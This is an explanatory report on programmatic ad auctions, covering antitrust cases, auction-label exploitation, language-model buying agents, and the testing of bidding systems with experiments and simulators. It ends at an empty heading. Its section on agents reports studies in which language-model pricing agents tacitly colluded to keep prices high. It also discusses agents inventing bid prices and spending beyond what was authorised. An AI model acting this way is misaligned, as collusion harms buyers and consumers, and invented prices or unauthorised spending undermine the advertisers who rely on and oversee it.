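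On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX or publish the code for DFP's final auction (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026). She also rejected a proposal that could have forced a sale of the rest of DFP later. She adopted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, with changes. Her reasons were initially sealed for 14 days (PPC Land, *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, 2026), so the exact rules were not public at first. The two sides had until 2 October to submit a joint final judgment (Fernandez, *Judge rejects AdX divestiture, accepts behavioural remedies in DOJ ad tech case*, 2026).

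Google (2025) had already offered to send AdX's live bids to rival ad servers and to let publishers set different floors for different buyers. It also proposed a ban on rebuilding First Look or Last Look, with a trustee to monitor compliance for three years. A ban on named features may be hard to enforce because software can produce the same effect in another way. This is presumably why Google's proposal refers to the "auction effects" of these features.

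### When the pricing label is misleading

Bidding software needs correct information about the auction's pricing rule. When an auction is labeled second-price, the software will bid close to the ad slot's full value to the advertiser, so a seller can gain by using that label and then charging more than the second price.

In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon, accusing it of doing this. They allege that Amazon told advertisers they would pay one cent more than the next-highest bid, but from 2019 added a hidden surcharge to its main search ads, which it called a "soft reserve price". They say the surcharge was applied after the auction had picked a winner, unlike an ordinary floor, and could raise the price as high as the winner's own bid.

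In one example from the complaint, a customer service agent told an advertiser that a $2 bid would cost $1.01 if the next bid was $1. With the alleged surcharge, the same click could cost up to $2. Advertisers allegedly paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in autumn 2020 and 79.1% in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says* (2026).

Advertisers might have noticed the surcharge by lowering their bids and watching the price. The complaint alleges that Amazon made this harder by combining many auctions in its reports, and that an employee suggested relaxing the limits on surcharges when seasonal changes would make the surcharges hard to detect. In December 2021, Amazon removed one such limit and prices rose over five days. More than 20 agencies and advertisers complained, and staff drafted a reply blaming holiday shopping.

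Amazon denies harming advertisers. It argues that the average price of a click on its main search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat between 2019 and 2024, while the share of clicks that led to sales increased. It also points out that no advertiser paid more than it had bid. A flat average price does not rule out harm, because advertisers might have bid and paid less if they had known how Amazon set its prices.

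A case involving PubMatic suggests that sellers can exploit how buyers' software responds to auction labels. Until 2024, Google's DSP bid slightly more when an SSP labelled an auction as second-price, according to anonymous sources in AdExchanger's *PubMatic’s Modified Relationship With DV360 Will Take A Toll On Revenue*. PubMatic reportedly won more auctions when it used that label.

A small increase could matter because several SSPs often offer the same ad slot. If the DSP bids $4.00 through one SSP and $4.05 through another, the five-cent difference may determine which SSP makes the sale, even though the advertiser gets the same impression either way.

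The DSP switched fully to first-price bidding in May 2024, and PubMatic projected that the change would reduce its revenue by $5 million. PubMatic's total revenue still grew by 13% in the third quarter, to $71.8 million, but the company expected the lost revenue to affect year-over-year comparisons until mid-2025. PubMatic did not publicly name the DSP or confirm the explanation about labels.

The reported facts do not establish that PubMatic's labels were false. A seller can exploit even an accurate label if the buyer responds to it too predictably. An SSP that ran a real second-price auction could have received the same extra bids, and a system that automatically tested different labels might have found the advantage without anyone understanding why it worked.

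A buyer can reduce this risk by checking what it pays instead of trusting the label. It can also compare bids for the same slot across SSPs to see whether it is paying more through one of them for no good reason.

### When a large buyer changes what it buys

PubMatic suffered another loss in July 2025, when a different large DSP suddenly reduced its spending. PubMatic's revenue for the third quarter fell to $68 million, 5% less than a year earlier. Spending from that DSP stabilised in August and September but remained lower than before.

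PubMatic again declined to name the buyer. AdExchanger's *How PubMatic Countered A Big DSP’s Spending Dip In Q3* inferred that it was The Trade Desk, because PubMatic's chief executive, Rajeev Goel, linked the recovery to changes PubMatic had made for The Trade Desk's new buying platform, Kokai. Goel said Kokai evaluated and bought ad space in a way PubMatic had not seen before.

PubMatic revised its machine learning to send Kokai a better mix of ad slots. It also helped agencies and other partners change their settings in the DSP. Goel credited these steps with stabilising the spending, though it might have levelled off anyway once Kokai's new way of buying had taken full effect.

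The case illustrates how one side's model can become outdated when the other side changes. An SSP uses a DSP's past purchases to predict which slots it will buy. Suppose Kokai shifts its bids toward video slots, but PubMatic's model keeps sending mostly requests for banner slots. Kokai buys less, and the model might then estimate that Kokai's budget has shrunk. It could respond by sending fewer requests of every kind, including those for video slots. To avoid this, PubMatic has to keep offering some slots that its model predicts Kokai will not buy.

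The Trade Desk might change how it buys because it seems to want fewer intermediaries between advertisers and publishers. Jed Dederick, one of its executives, testified in the Google case that the company "exclusively represents the interests of advertisers and ad buyers". Goel also said The Trade Desk had made clear that maximising publishers' revenue was not its business. According to AdExchanger, the company now calls SSPs "resellers" and has been connecting directly to publishers through a service called OpenPath. This preference does not explain the July drop, however, and would be irrelevant to it if AdExchanger has identified the wrong buyer.

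Both PubMatic cases also show the risk of depending on a few large buyers. An SSP with 100 equally large customers loses 0.5% of its revenue if one of them halves its spending, but an SSP that gets 30% of its revenue from a single DSP loses 15% if that DSP does the same. Even if the DSP represents thousands of advertisers, the SSP has little protection when one software update changes how the DSP bids for all of them.

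OpenX suffered a much larger loss after Project Poirot. Its revenue from Google's DSP fell 40%, which contributed to its decision to lay off 45% of its staff, according to testimony in the court's opinion. Poirot worked as Google intended, so better software testing would not have prevented this loss.

An SSP can protect itself more directly by finding other buyers. PubMatic has been recruiting advertisers and smaller DSPs to Activate, a service that lets them buy from it more directly. The number of customers using Activate grew by 35% in the first nine months of 2025. Better machine learning can help an SSP recover after a large buyer changes its software, but it may not help much in predicting the change. Although an SSP can learn from billions of individual bids, it may see only a few major DSP redesigns in a decade.

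## What changes when language models buy the advertising?

Language models have begun to take over some of the planning and negotiating from agency staff, but autobidders still place the bids. The known purchases involving language models are small, and a person usually approves them before any money is spent. Most of the published results come from companies that sell the service. The new risks arise mainly because these systems act on written instructions and exchange text with other companies' software.

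### What advertising agents do

An advertising agent is a language-model system that plans, negotiates or adjusts campaigns. Given a budget and a description of the audience, it might search for ad space, negotiate a price, set up the campaign and report on the results. To do this, it has to operate other companies' software, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes some of the tools that ad companies offer to agents in this way. Adform, a DSP, offers 29 tools that can only read data. X offers 23, ten of which can change live accounts.

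Most agents work through an autobidder. A language model usually takes seconds to answer, which is too slow for an auction, so the agent chooses the settings and the autobidder places the bids. If an agent doubles the shoe shop's daily budget, for example, the pacing software raises the shop's bids until it spends the new amount. In other cases, the agent agrees on a fixed price with a publisher, without an auction.

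IAB Tech Lab wants to bring agents closer to the auction. In February 2026 it named its standards for agents the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols, or AAMP, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP* (2026). One of these standards sets rules for running agent code inside an auction system. The code can communicate only with the program in charge, which can reject any change the agent proposes. The code must be very fast and need not contain a language model.

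According to Rijo, nearly all the advertising agents in use by August 2026 either made recommendations or waited for approval. These are the two with the least freedom among the four kinds of software the OECD distinguishes. The other two are software that acts unless someone stops it and software that acts alone.

### One purchase under the Ad Context Protocol

Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. AdCP (2026) defines tools that a buyer's agent can call on a publisher's ad server.

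Suppose a car maker wants to show video ads in the United States. Its agent sends the seller's agent a brief in ordinary language and gets back a list of matching products. The car maker's agent checks which ad formats those products accept, then sends a request to create a "media buy", which names the chosen products and a budget for each. In an example from Prebid's *create_media_buy*, a guide to open-source software for sellers, an invented car brand called Luxe Motors spends $50,000 on a package of premium video. The reply gives the purchase an identifier and the status "pending_approval".

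The buyer's agent also has to upload the ads, which can take minutes to days, according to AdCP's guide for agents. Once the campaign is running, the agent can get a delivery report in about a minute. This is far too slow for bidding on single impressions, but quick compared with people negotiating by email.

In Prebid's software, an order waits if the seller requires manual approval, if the ads are missing, or if the start date is in the future. Otherwise it becomes active immediately. A "pending_approval" status therefore does not mean that the car maker's staff are checking the purchase. The seller's approval means that the seller accepts the order, but the buyer has to decide separately whether its agent needs permission to commit $50,000. If the agent can send the request without asking anyone, it is possible that nobody at the car maker authorised that particular purchase.

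Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists tools that create campaigns, ad sets and ads in a paused state, plus a separate tool that activates them and starts the spending. On X, everything an agent creates also starts paused, and the agent is limited to what the user's own login can see. But an agent with access to all the tools on Meta's list could create a campaign and then activate it. The pause protects the advertiser only if a person has to confirm the activation, or if the agent has no access to the activation tool.

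### How much have agents bought?

The first test with published results was a campaign for the drinks company Geloso, which ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The agency Butler/Till built an agent on Anthropic's Claude that exchanged messages with PubMatic's system. The two companies called the campaign "fully autonomous", according to MediaPost's *Agents Ran Entire Butler/Till Campaign, They Share Results*. Digiday's *Butler/Till’s first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* reports, however, that agency staff wrote the brief and approved the ad space that PubMatic's agent had selected, and that PubMatic's existing technology then carried out the purchase.

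Butler/Till would not disclose the budget. The companies reported 40% more impressions and a 30% lower CPM, but these are roughly the same result, since 40% more impressions for the same money means a CPM about 29% lower. Most of the saving seems to have come from skipping the DSP, because the cost of intermediaries fell by 82%. PubMatic's Activate service already let advertisers buy from it more directly without a language model, so the test can't show how much of the saving, if any, came from the agents.

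A later test removed the SSP as well. For four weeks in July and August 2026, a Butler/Till agent bought streaming audio and podcast ads directly from an agent belonging to the radio company iHeartMedia. The agents spent just under $10,000 for an agricultural client, according to Digiday's *Butler/Till extends agentic media buying tests into audio with iHeartMedia*. Butler/Till said CPMs were 42% below the client's benchmark for direct buying. iHeartMedia (2026) adds in its press release that 48% of the podcast impressions were in the middle of an episode, where listeners can't skip them, compared with 33% in the traditional plan.

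Brinsa (2026), in *Faster Buying Won’t Fix Programmatic Waste*, points out that the benchmark came from the client's earlier buying, and that the podcast figure compares delivered ads with planned ones. Neither comparison used a second campaign running at the same time. The seller, iHeartMedia, also had good reason to offer its launch partner an attractive price, because it was launching a new way to sell its ads.

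PubMatic said it had run more than 250 campaigns with agents by the time it reported its fourth-quarter 2025 results, according to AdExchanger's *PubMatic Is All In On Agentic AI*. It did not say how much money they involved. Its chief executive predicts that agents will carry out 25% of digital advertising by 2028 and 50% by 2030. PubMatic has a financial interest in advertisers believing this prediction, because it charges an extra fee for these campaigns on top of its usual share.

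Some other participants describe a much smaller market. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages ads for publishers, said in spring 2026 that the company's own tests involved budgets "in the dollars", according to Digiday's *The case for and against agentic media buying*. In October, IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) described an industry still focused on experiments and efficiency.

The paper company Georgia-Pacific has decided not to use buying agents yet. Its head of digital media, Paras Shah, argues in Digiday's *‘Waste in the system’* that an agent would only repeat the existing waste faster. The company had been buying through more than 30 SSPs, many of which offered the same ad space. It cut that number by about 80% and began assessing ad space before bidding on it. Brinsa reports that Georgia-Pacific's CPMs fell by 17% to 44%, depending on the brand and period. The savings in Butler/Till's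 tests were similar, but both sets of figures come from the companies involved.

Data from the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, gives some support to Shah's argument. Early in 2026, better-performing advertisers turned 54% of their programmatic spending into impressions that met quality standards, compared with 32.1% for weaker ones. Fees accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the difference and poor ad space for 19.4, so an agent that only removes fees would leave most of the gap.

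People in the industry also disagree about whether direct deals between agents are a good way to buy ads. Publishers who support them expect to keep money that now goes to intermediaries. Jeff Green, who runs The Trade Desk, argues that connecting one advertiser to one publisher gives access to very little ad space, and that agents need the open market. His company sells access to that market, but his objection has some merit. Rivals' bids help set the price in an auction, whereas an advertiser making a private deal has to know what else it could buy and for how much. It therefore benefits only if its agent compares enough offers.

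### Language models that set prices

There seems to be no public study of language models bidding in live ad auctions. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received the prices from the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights for the next round, because it had no other memory. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

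With a production cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal and warned against undermining it, profits came close to the highest possible level. Prices were substantially lower under the other set, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

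The written plans suggested a possible cause. Of their 239 sentences about price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulations, erased an agent's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with their own cuts, which faded over several rounds. The Q-learning bidders without memory could not punish a rival in this way.

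The main experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and ran in December 2023 and January 2024. Fish and colleagues later repeated the pricing test with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model that OpenAI released in December 2025. Prices still didn't fall to the competitive level of 1.47. The median was 1.72, about halfway between that level and the single owner's price.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 in first-price auctions in March 2024. Two bidders valued an item equally and learned after each round what the lowest winning bid would have been. One set of instructions stated that lower bids bring higher profits when they win, and the other stated that higher bids win more often. Each version had 12 runs of 300 rounds.

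With the first version of the instructions, each of the two bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, which left about 77% for the seller. With the second version, each made 0.6%, and the seller received about 99%. A single clause in the instructions therefore changed the seller's share by 22 percentage points.

If both bidders bid 77% of the value, either could nearly double its profit by bidding slightly more, as in the Q-learning experiments. Telling Q-learning programs the lowest winning bid mostly stopped them from bidding low, whereas GPT-4 bid low even with that information. But the instructions drew attention to the benefits of bidding low, so the result may be due as much to that hint as to anything the bidders learned about each other.

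### How similar do the models have to be?

Fish and colleagues' main experiments used two copies of the same model with the same goal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025. Each agent was given its own sales figures but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to maximise short-term profit.

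| Competing sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---:|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

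Prices fell a lot when the agents differed in goals, data or type of algorithm, but not when they differed in model size. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Adding a third seller raised prices, though the agents took longer to settle. With five sellers, collusion did not last. Keppo and colleagues found similar patterns with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model. Telling the agents to avoid collusion affected their behaviour.

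Advertisers' agents benefit when they all keep bids low, just as sellers' agents benefit when they all keep prices high. Advertisers usually have different budgets, targets and data, which should make it harder for their agents to keep bids low. An agency that gives all its clients the same agent, with the same instructions and data, removes some of those differences.

The pricing results may be more relevant to publishers' sales agents, which set prices for ad space as the models in the experiments did. If several publishers used the same model and could see each other's prices, ads sold through direct deals might become more expensive. Nobody has tested this with real sales agents, and the experiments left out much of what happens in ad sales, such as negotiation and limited ad space.

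When rivals use the same model, their bids can also move together without collusion. In simulated first-price auctions with 20 models, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a small correlation between bids from copies of the same model and practically none between bids from different models.

An advertising platform knows when rival advertisers use its autobidder, but two agencies might not know that their agents use the same language model. The model's developer might not see the prices the agents agree to, yet an update to the model could change both agents' behavior on the same day.

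### Bargaining in words

An autobidder gives the seller a bid, whereas an agent can reveal much more. Suppose the airline would pay up to a $6 CPM and a publisher would accept $4. If the airline's agent includes the $6 limit in its brief, the publisher's agent has little reason to offer a lower price. The airline could avoid this by keeping the limit in separate software that accepts or rejects offers without showing the limit to the language model.

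If agents for two rival advertisers could exchange messages, they could also explicitly agree not to compete for the same podcast. The models in Fish and colleagues' experiments could communicate only through prices. An explicit agreement might do more damage than tacit collusion, but it would leave messages that investigators could read.

A seller can already exploit an autobidder by learning from its past bids and raising the floor price. If a language model is buying, the seller may also be able to influence the model through product descriptions. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on language models that shop for consumers. In that work, platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the models' biases without any agreement, and consumers lost out. An ad-buying agent also chooses from descriptions written by sellers, so it could have the same weakness.

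Agents can also get prices wrong without a seller's influence. In July 2026, IAB Tech Lab added a field to its standards that records where a price came from. The field is meant to stop buying agents from making up bid prices when they have no market data, according to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices*. An autobidder can also use a bad estimate, but it calculates its bid from data that engineers can check, whereas a language model may produce a plausible figure with no data behind it. The new field helps only if the receiving software checks it and rejects prices without a valid source.

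### Who enforces the budget?

An advertiser can limit an agent's spending to $1,000 a day either by stating the limit in the agent's instructions or by using software that refuses any purchase that would exceed it. A limit in the instructions depends on the model remembering it, interpreting it correctly and adding up its spending without mistakes. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording changed models' behaviour considerably, which is a reason for caution about relying on instructions.

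An example order in Scope3's *Media Buy* has a total budget of $25,000, a daily cap of $1,000 and a price of $27.50 per thousand impressions, including $2.50 for data. Because the cap is a separate field in the order, ordinary software can enforce it whatever the language model writes afterwards.

A limit on each order may still not be enough. Suppose an agent sends a $25,000 order, gets no reply because of a network fault and sends the order again. If the seller's software treats the second message as a new order, the advertiser has committed $50,000, although each order is within its limit. A limit on the whole account would stop the second order, as would a rule that two requests with the same identifier count as one. When ToneDen's software set budgets far too high in 2022, a similar overall limit capped the losses.

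Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, recommends giving each agent only the access its job requires. An agent that watches campaigns for problems needs to read data but not change anything. One that prepares campaigns doesn't need permission to launch them. If an agent is allowed to spend, its permission should specify whose money it can use and how much.

Agencies say people stay in control. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media, part of one of the largest agency groups, said on a panel in November 2026 that no task should be fully autonomous. Harden described a system in which one agent builds a campaign, a second checks it against the rules, and a person gives final approval. Brinsa wants clients to check whether the software enforces that approval. If the agent's login can start a campaign without it, only company policy requires the human check.

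Approval can also become less careful as agents get faster. PubMatic says its tests cut campaign setup time by 98%, and agencies hope to take on more clients as a result. Someone who used to approve five campaigns a day might then have to approve fifty, with a tenth of the time for each. Limits in software don't have this problem, but a campaign can stay within its budget and still not be worth buying.

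## How well do the models match real ad markets?

The models match some real bidding fairly well. A simple learning model can forecast advertisers' bids on Bing with an average error of about 12%. But outsiders can't test the models' most important predictions, which are about whether bids cycle, bidders collude or faults spread from one bidder to another in a live market. Those outcomes depend on how bidders react to each other, and published data rarely cover that.

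### What outsiders can't see

A bid alone does not reveal what an impression is worth to the bidder. Suppose an advertiser bids a $3 CPM. It might value the impressions at $3 and bid that amount, value them at $5 and shade its bid, or value them at $2.50 and multiply that value by 1.2. If it loses to a rival that values them at $4, the outcome is inefficient only in the second case.

Even researchers who get access to private auction data can't always publish it in full. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) analysed bids from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*. Both worked with Microsoft Research, but they could not publish the exact number of bidders. Advertisers see only their own side of the market. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025), from an advertiser that writes its own bidding software for shopping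 ads, describes the auction's exact rules as a "blackbox".

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* gives two reasons why exchanges struggle to measure the effect of their own rule changes from price records alone. Exchanges switched to first-price rules at different times, so some advertisers may have moved their spending from one exchange to another. Prices also vary with the economy, the season and the type of publisher.

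### Inferring an advertiser's value

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) estimated values by assuming that advertisers learn reasonably well from experience. Earlier methods assumed that every advertiser was already responding perfectly to the others, which is unlikely in a market where new campaigns start every day.

The method relies on regret, which is how much more an advertiser would have gained from the best single bid, chosen in hindsight. Suppose the shoe shop enters four second-price auctions, each for one click.

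| Auction | Shop's bid | Highest rival bid | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $3 | Wins, pays $3 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $2 | Loses |
| 3 | $2.50 | $1 | Wins, pays $1 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $4 | Loses |

The shop gets two clicks for $4. A constant bid of $2.50 would have bought two clicks for $3, a bid of $3.50 would have bought three for $6, and a bid of $4.50 would have bought all four for $10. The best of these bids depends on what a click is worth to the shop, so we can try several values and see which one makes the shop's regret smallest.

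| Assumed value per click | Actual gain | Gain from best fixed bid | Regret | Regret as share of best gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | $0 | $1 | $1 | 100% |
| $3 | $2 | $3 | $1 | 33% |
| $4 | $4 | $6 | $2 | 33% |
| $5 | $6 | $10 | $4 | 40% |

Regret is lowest for values from $2 to $3 when measured in dollars, and for values from $3 to $4 when measured as a share of the best possible gain. Nekipelov and colleagues used the share because it allows comparisons between ads with very different values. The range of plausible values usually narrows with many more auctions.

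Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine Bing accounts in the same industry. These advertisers changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, so they probably used software. In each account, almost 30% of the ads had practically no regret. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0% and 40% of the best gain. The researchers think some bids had settled while others were still adjusting. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value.

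These regret figures are the lowest possible, because the method assigns each advertiser the value that minimises its regret. The method also assumes that values stay constant all week and that advertisers maximise profit, but autobidders with a return target do not maximise profit. Low regret also does not prove that bids are stable, because a bidder can do well on average while its bids cycle.

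The sample is also narrow. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) extended the method to auctions for individual impressions, but it too concentrates on advertisers that changed their bids unusually often, with nine in each of six markets.

### Can a learning model predict bids?

A harder test is to forecast bids that were not used to fit the model. Noti and Syrgkanis used two weeks of data on thousands of bidders across 13 popular keywords. An internal Microsoft system had estimated how many clicks each advertiser would have won, and what they would have cost, if it had bid at each of 12 levels between a tenth of its actual bid and five times that bid.

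The main model first estimates an advertiser's value from its regret. Every hour, it checks whether a slightly higher bid would have increased the advertiser's gain, and moves the bid a small step in the better direction. The alternatives tested were a best-response model, which chooses the bid that would have been best in the previous hour, and standard forecasting methods that use only past bids.

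| Model | Average error, similar conditions | Average error, changed conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest, past bids only | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model, past bids only | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Gradual learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response | 27.4% | 19.7% |

For similar conditions, the models learned from the first 90% of each advertiser's bids and forecast the rest. For changed conditions, they learned from bids at night and forecast days when bids were clearly higher. The forecasts cover different lengths of time, so the two columns are not comparable.

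Gradual learning beat best response in both tests, which suggests that advertisers adjust their bids in small steps. It also beat the standard methods under changed conditions, but this may be weaker evidence of how advertisers learn, because a neural network that Noti and Syrgkanis gave the same information about clicks and costs had only slightly higher error than the learning model.

They also found that many advertisers seem to want more than profit. Adding a preference for a certain level of visibility improved the forecasts for 68% of bidders and cut the average error under similar conditions from 12.0% to 10.8%.

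However, the change from night to day happens every day, so this test can't show how advertisers would respond to a new auction rule. The model also received the real clicks and costs up to the hour before each forecast. It never had to predict how rivals would react, so it could pass this test and still be wrong about whether the market as a whole cycles.

### Why ordinary A/B tests mislead

Platforms can run experiments instead of relying on models. In an A/B test, a platform gives a new version of its software to a random half of its users or campaigns and compares them with the other half. In an ad market, however, the two halves affect each other.

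*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, gives the example of an advertiser with a $100 budget that pays $20 per impression. The existing software already spends the whole budget. The platform then tests a version that is better at finding interested users, and the advertiser buys three impressions among users assigned to the new version and two among the rest.

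| | Spent on users with old version | Spent on users with new version | Apparent gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary test, one shared budget | $40 | $60 | 50% |
| Separate $50 budgets | $50 | $50 | 0% |

The ordinary test shows a 50% gain in revenue, but the platform would still earn only $100 if every user had the new version. The test has moved spending from one group to the other. (The new version might still be better for the advertiser, if the users it finds buy more.)

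Dividing campaigns instead of users creates a similar problem. If half the campaigns get software that bids more aggressively, they take impressions from the other half. Once every campaign has the same software, this advantage disappears, and the only effect may be higher prices. Advertisers that run their own tests have this problem too. If a shop tries new bidding software on half of its products, a product from each half can enter the same auction.

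### Splitting the budgets

Liu and colleagues avoid this by creating two smaller markets. They randomly divide the users into two groups and make two copies of every campaign, one for each group. Each copy gets a share of the campaign's budget proportional to its group's size, and its pacing software tracks only that copy's spending. One market runs the old version and the other runs the new one.

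Liu and colleagues found that ordinary tests typically overestimated effects by "one to two times" compared with this design. If that means the size of the error, a true gain of 1% would appear as 2% to 3%. They had not yet seen the error make a loss look like a gain, but they thought it could happen.

Budget-split tests also detect smaller effects than tests that divide campaigns. In two real marketplaces, an effect that a budget-split test would detect 80% of the time would be detected by a campaign test only 5% of the time in one and 12% in the other. These tests give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the campaign test in the first marketplace would be about as likely to report an effect when none existed as when one did. Chen attributes part of this weakness to the large differences between campaign budgets.

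Another option, the switchback test, alternates the whole market between the two versions. It performed no better, detecting the effect about 5% of the time in both marketplaces. Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. For example, if the new version overspends in the morning, the old version has less money in the afternoon.

Budget splitting works only if the smaller markets behave like the full one. This is plausible with millions of users, but less so for a campaign aimed at a few hundred people. Several later designs deal with other limitations:

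- Liao, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria*, divided Meta's market into submarkets and ran a budget-split test in each. This allows tests to run in parallel, but some interference remains, so they also developed a statistical correction.
- *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (2026) adapts budget splitting to tests of reserve prices. A high reserve price can leave one group with far fewer impressions than the other.
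- *LACRM* (2026) uses a language model to help identify which advertisers compete, then gives each group of competitors the same version. Rivalries that the model misses can still distort the result.
- *BAFF* (2026) addresses interference through shared training data. If two bidding models learn from the same records, the ads that one buys can change the other's predictions.

On the open web, a DSP can split its own clients' budgets between two test markets, but not the budgets of advertisers that use other DSPs. Those rivals bid in both markets from the same budget, so what they spend in one can affect their bids in the other.

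### What the simulators leave out

Simulators let researchers change one thing at a time without risking real money. Amazon's AuctionGym simulates simple first-price and second-price auctions. Alibaba's AuctionNet (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) is larger and partly based on real data. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi, 2023) presents a model built at Amazon in which bidders learn from limited information. Two newer simulators are PlatformBid (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) and DynamAuction (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026).

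| Simulator | Based on real data | Invented | Do rivals adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuctionGym | Nothing | Users, values and bidders | Accounts differ |
| AuctionNet | Patterns in shoppers and ad values | Individual impressions and 48 bidders | Only if they bid live |
| Amazon's learning model | Aggregate bids, in one part of the study | Learning rules, and values in the other part | Yes |
| PlatformBid | AuctionNet's patterns | Bidders, a price floor and sales events | Yes |
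| DynamAuction | Nothing | Everything | No |

Patard and colleagues say AuctionGym has configurable competition, but Su and colleagues say it ignores the influence of other bidders. AuctionGym has no budgets, so it can't be used to study pacing.

AuctionNet creates artificial shoppers with a generative model trained on Alibaba's data. A second model predicts what each shopper is worth to each type of advertiser at different times. In each simulated period, 48 autobidders compete for about 500,000 impressions and can change their multipliers 48 times. More than 1,500 teams used the simulator in a four-month competition at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference.

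Su and colleagues compared 100,000 simulated shoppers with 100,000 real ones. The two groups were broadly similar, with some errors, such as in the share of shoppers at one membership level. But the comparison covered only the shoppers and their predicted values, not bids, prices or reactions to rivals. The simulator also assumes that all value predictions are accurate, so it can't reproduce failures caused by bad predictions.

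Many studies don't let AuctionNet's rivals react to the bidder being tested. *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning (OIL)* (2024) takes the rivals' bids from AuctionNet's records and assumes that the tested bidder does not affect them. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) also fixes the bids of the other 47 advertisers in its main comparison, though it lets them respond in a separate test. In a real market, if the airline's new autobidder took impressions from the shoe shop in the morning, the shop would have money left over and might bid more in the afternoon. Fixed bids rule out that response, so the airline's autobidder looks better than it is.

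*AIGB-R1* (2026) rebuilds AuctionNet as an interactive simulator and compares its values, sales and prices with those in the AuctionNet dataset. A close match would show that the copy is accurate, but not that it resembles a real ad market, because the dataset also comes from a simulation.

### When all the bidders can respond

PlatformBid lets all 48 bidders respond to each other, and its results reproduce a problem with ordinary A/B tests, which can show a gain that disappears when everyone adopts the new method. When half the advertisers used a method called GAVE, they averaged 356 conversions (sales or similar results), 17% more than the average of about 304 for the half using an older method. When all 48 used GAVE, they averaged 335, fewer than the 348 they averaged when all used the older method. The two halves contained different advertisers, which may explain part of the 17% difference.

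Yang and colleagues also describe advertisers lowering their bids together, especially when sales were rare, and call this collusive. But each program might have cut its bids just to meet its own cost target. To prevent these joint drops, the team added a floor at 80% of the winning price in AuctionNet's data. Researchers studying whether autobidders keep prices low would first have to remove that floor.

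Yang and colleagues tested their new bidding method, BidFlow, on the video platform Kuaishou for 13 days. Advertiser spending rose by 0.30% and a measure of conversions by 0.68%, compared with the method already in use. They say this confirms that the simulator predicts live results, but one live comparison is weak evidence for or against that. In the simulated setting they treat as the counterpart to this test, a variant of the older method scored better overall than BidFlow.

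Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi used two learning methods, one in which bidders see what every bid would have earned and one in which they see only their own results. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, theory predicts average revenue of 0.33 under both pricing rules. Average revenue in their simulations was between 0.32 and 0.35, with no sign of the very low first-price bids found in some Q-learning experiments.

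They also studied soft floors, which resemble the "soft reserve price" in the FTC's case against Amazon. If the top two bids are $4 and $1, a soft floor of $2 makes the winner pay $2, and a soft floor of $5 makes it pay its full $4. In an artificial example with two types of search, soft floors could raise revenue even when all bidders were alike. We can't infer from this example how much any surcharge raised prices on Amazon's own site.

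Chen and colleagues also took aggregate bids from a large shopping site and searched for the values that would make their simulated bidders bid the same way. A good match would not confirm that real advertisers learn like the simulated ones, because a different learning rule with different values might fit the bids equally well.

Unlike the others, DynamAuction accounts for the fact that an impression's value can fall when the same person has recently seen the ad. But it models only one buyer and draws rival bids from a fixed distribution. Patard and colleagues designed it to test how well a single bidder plans ahead, so it can't show how a market of such bidders would behave.

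### What data would outsiders need?

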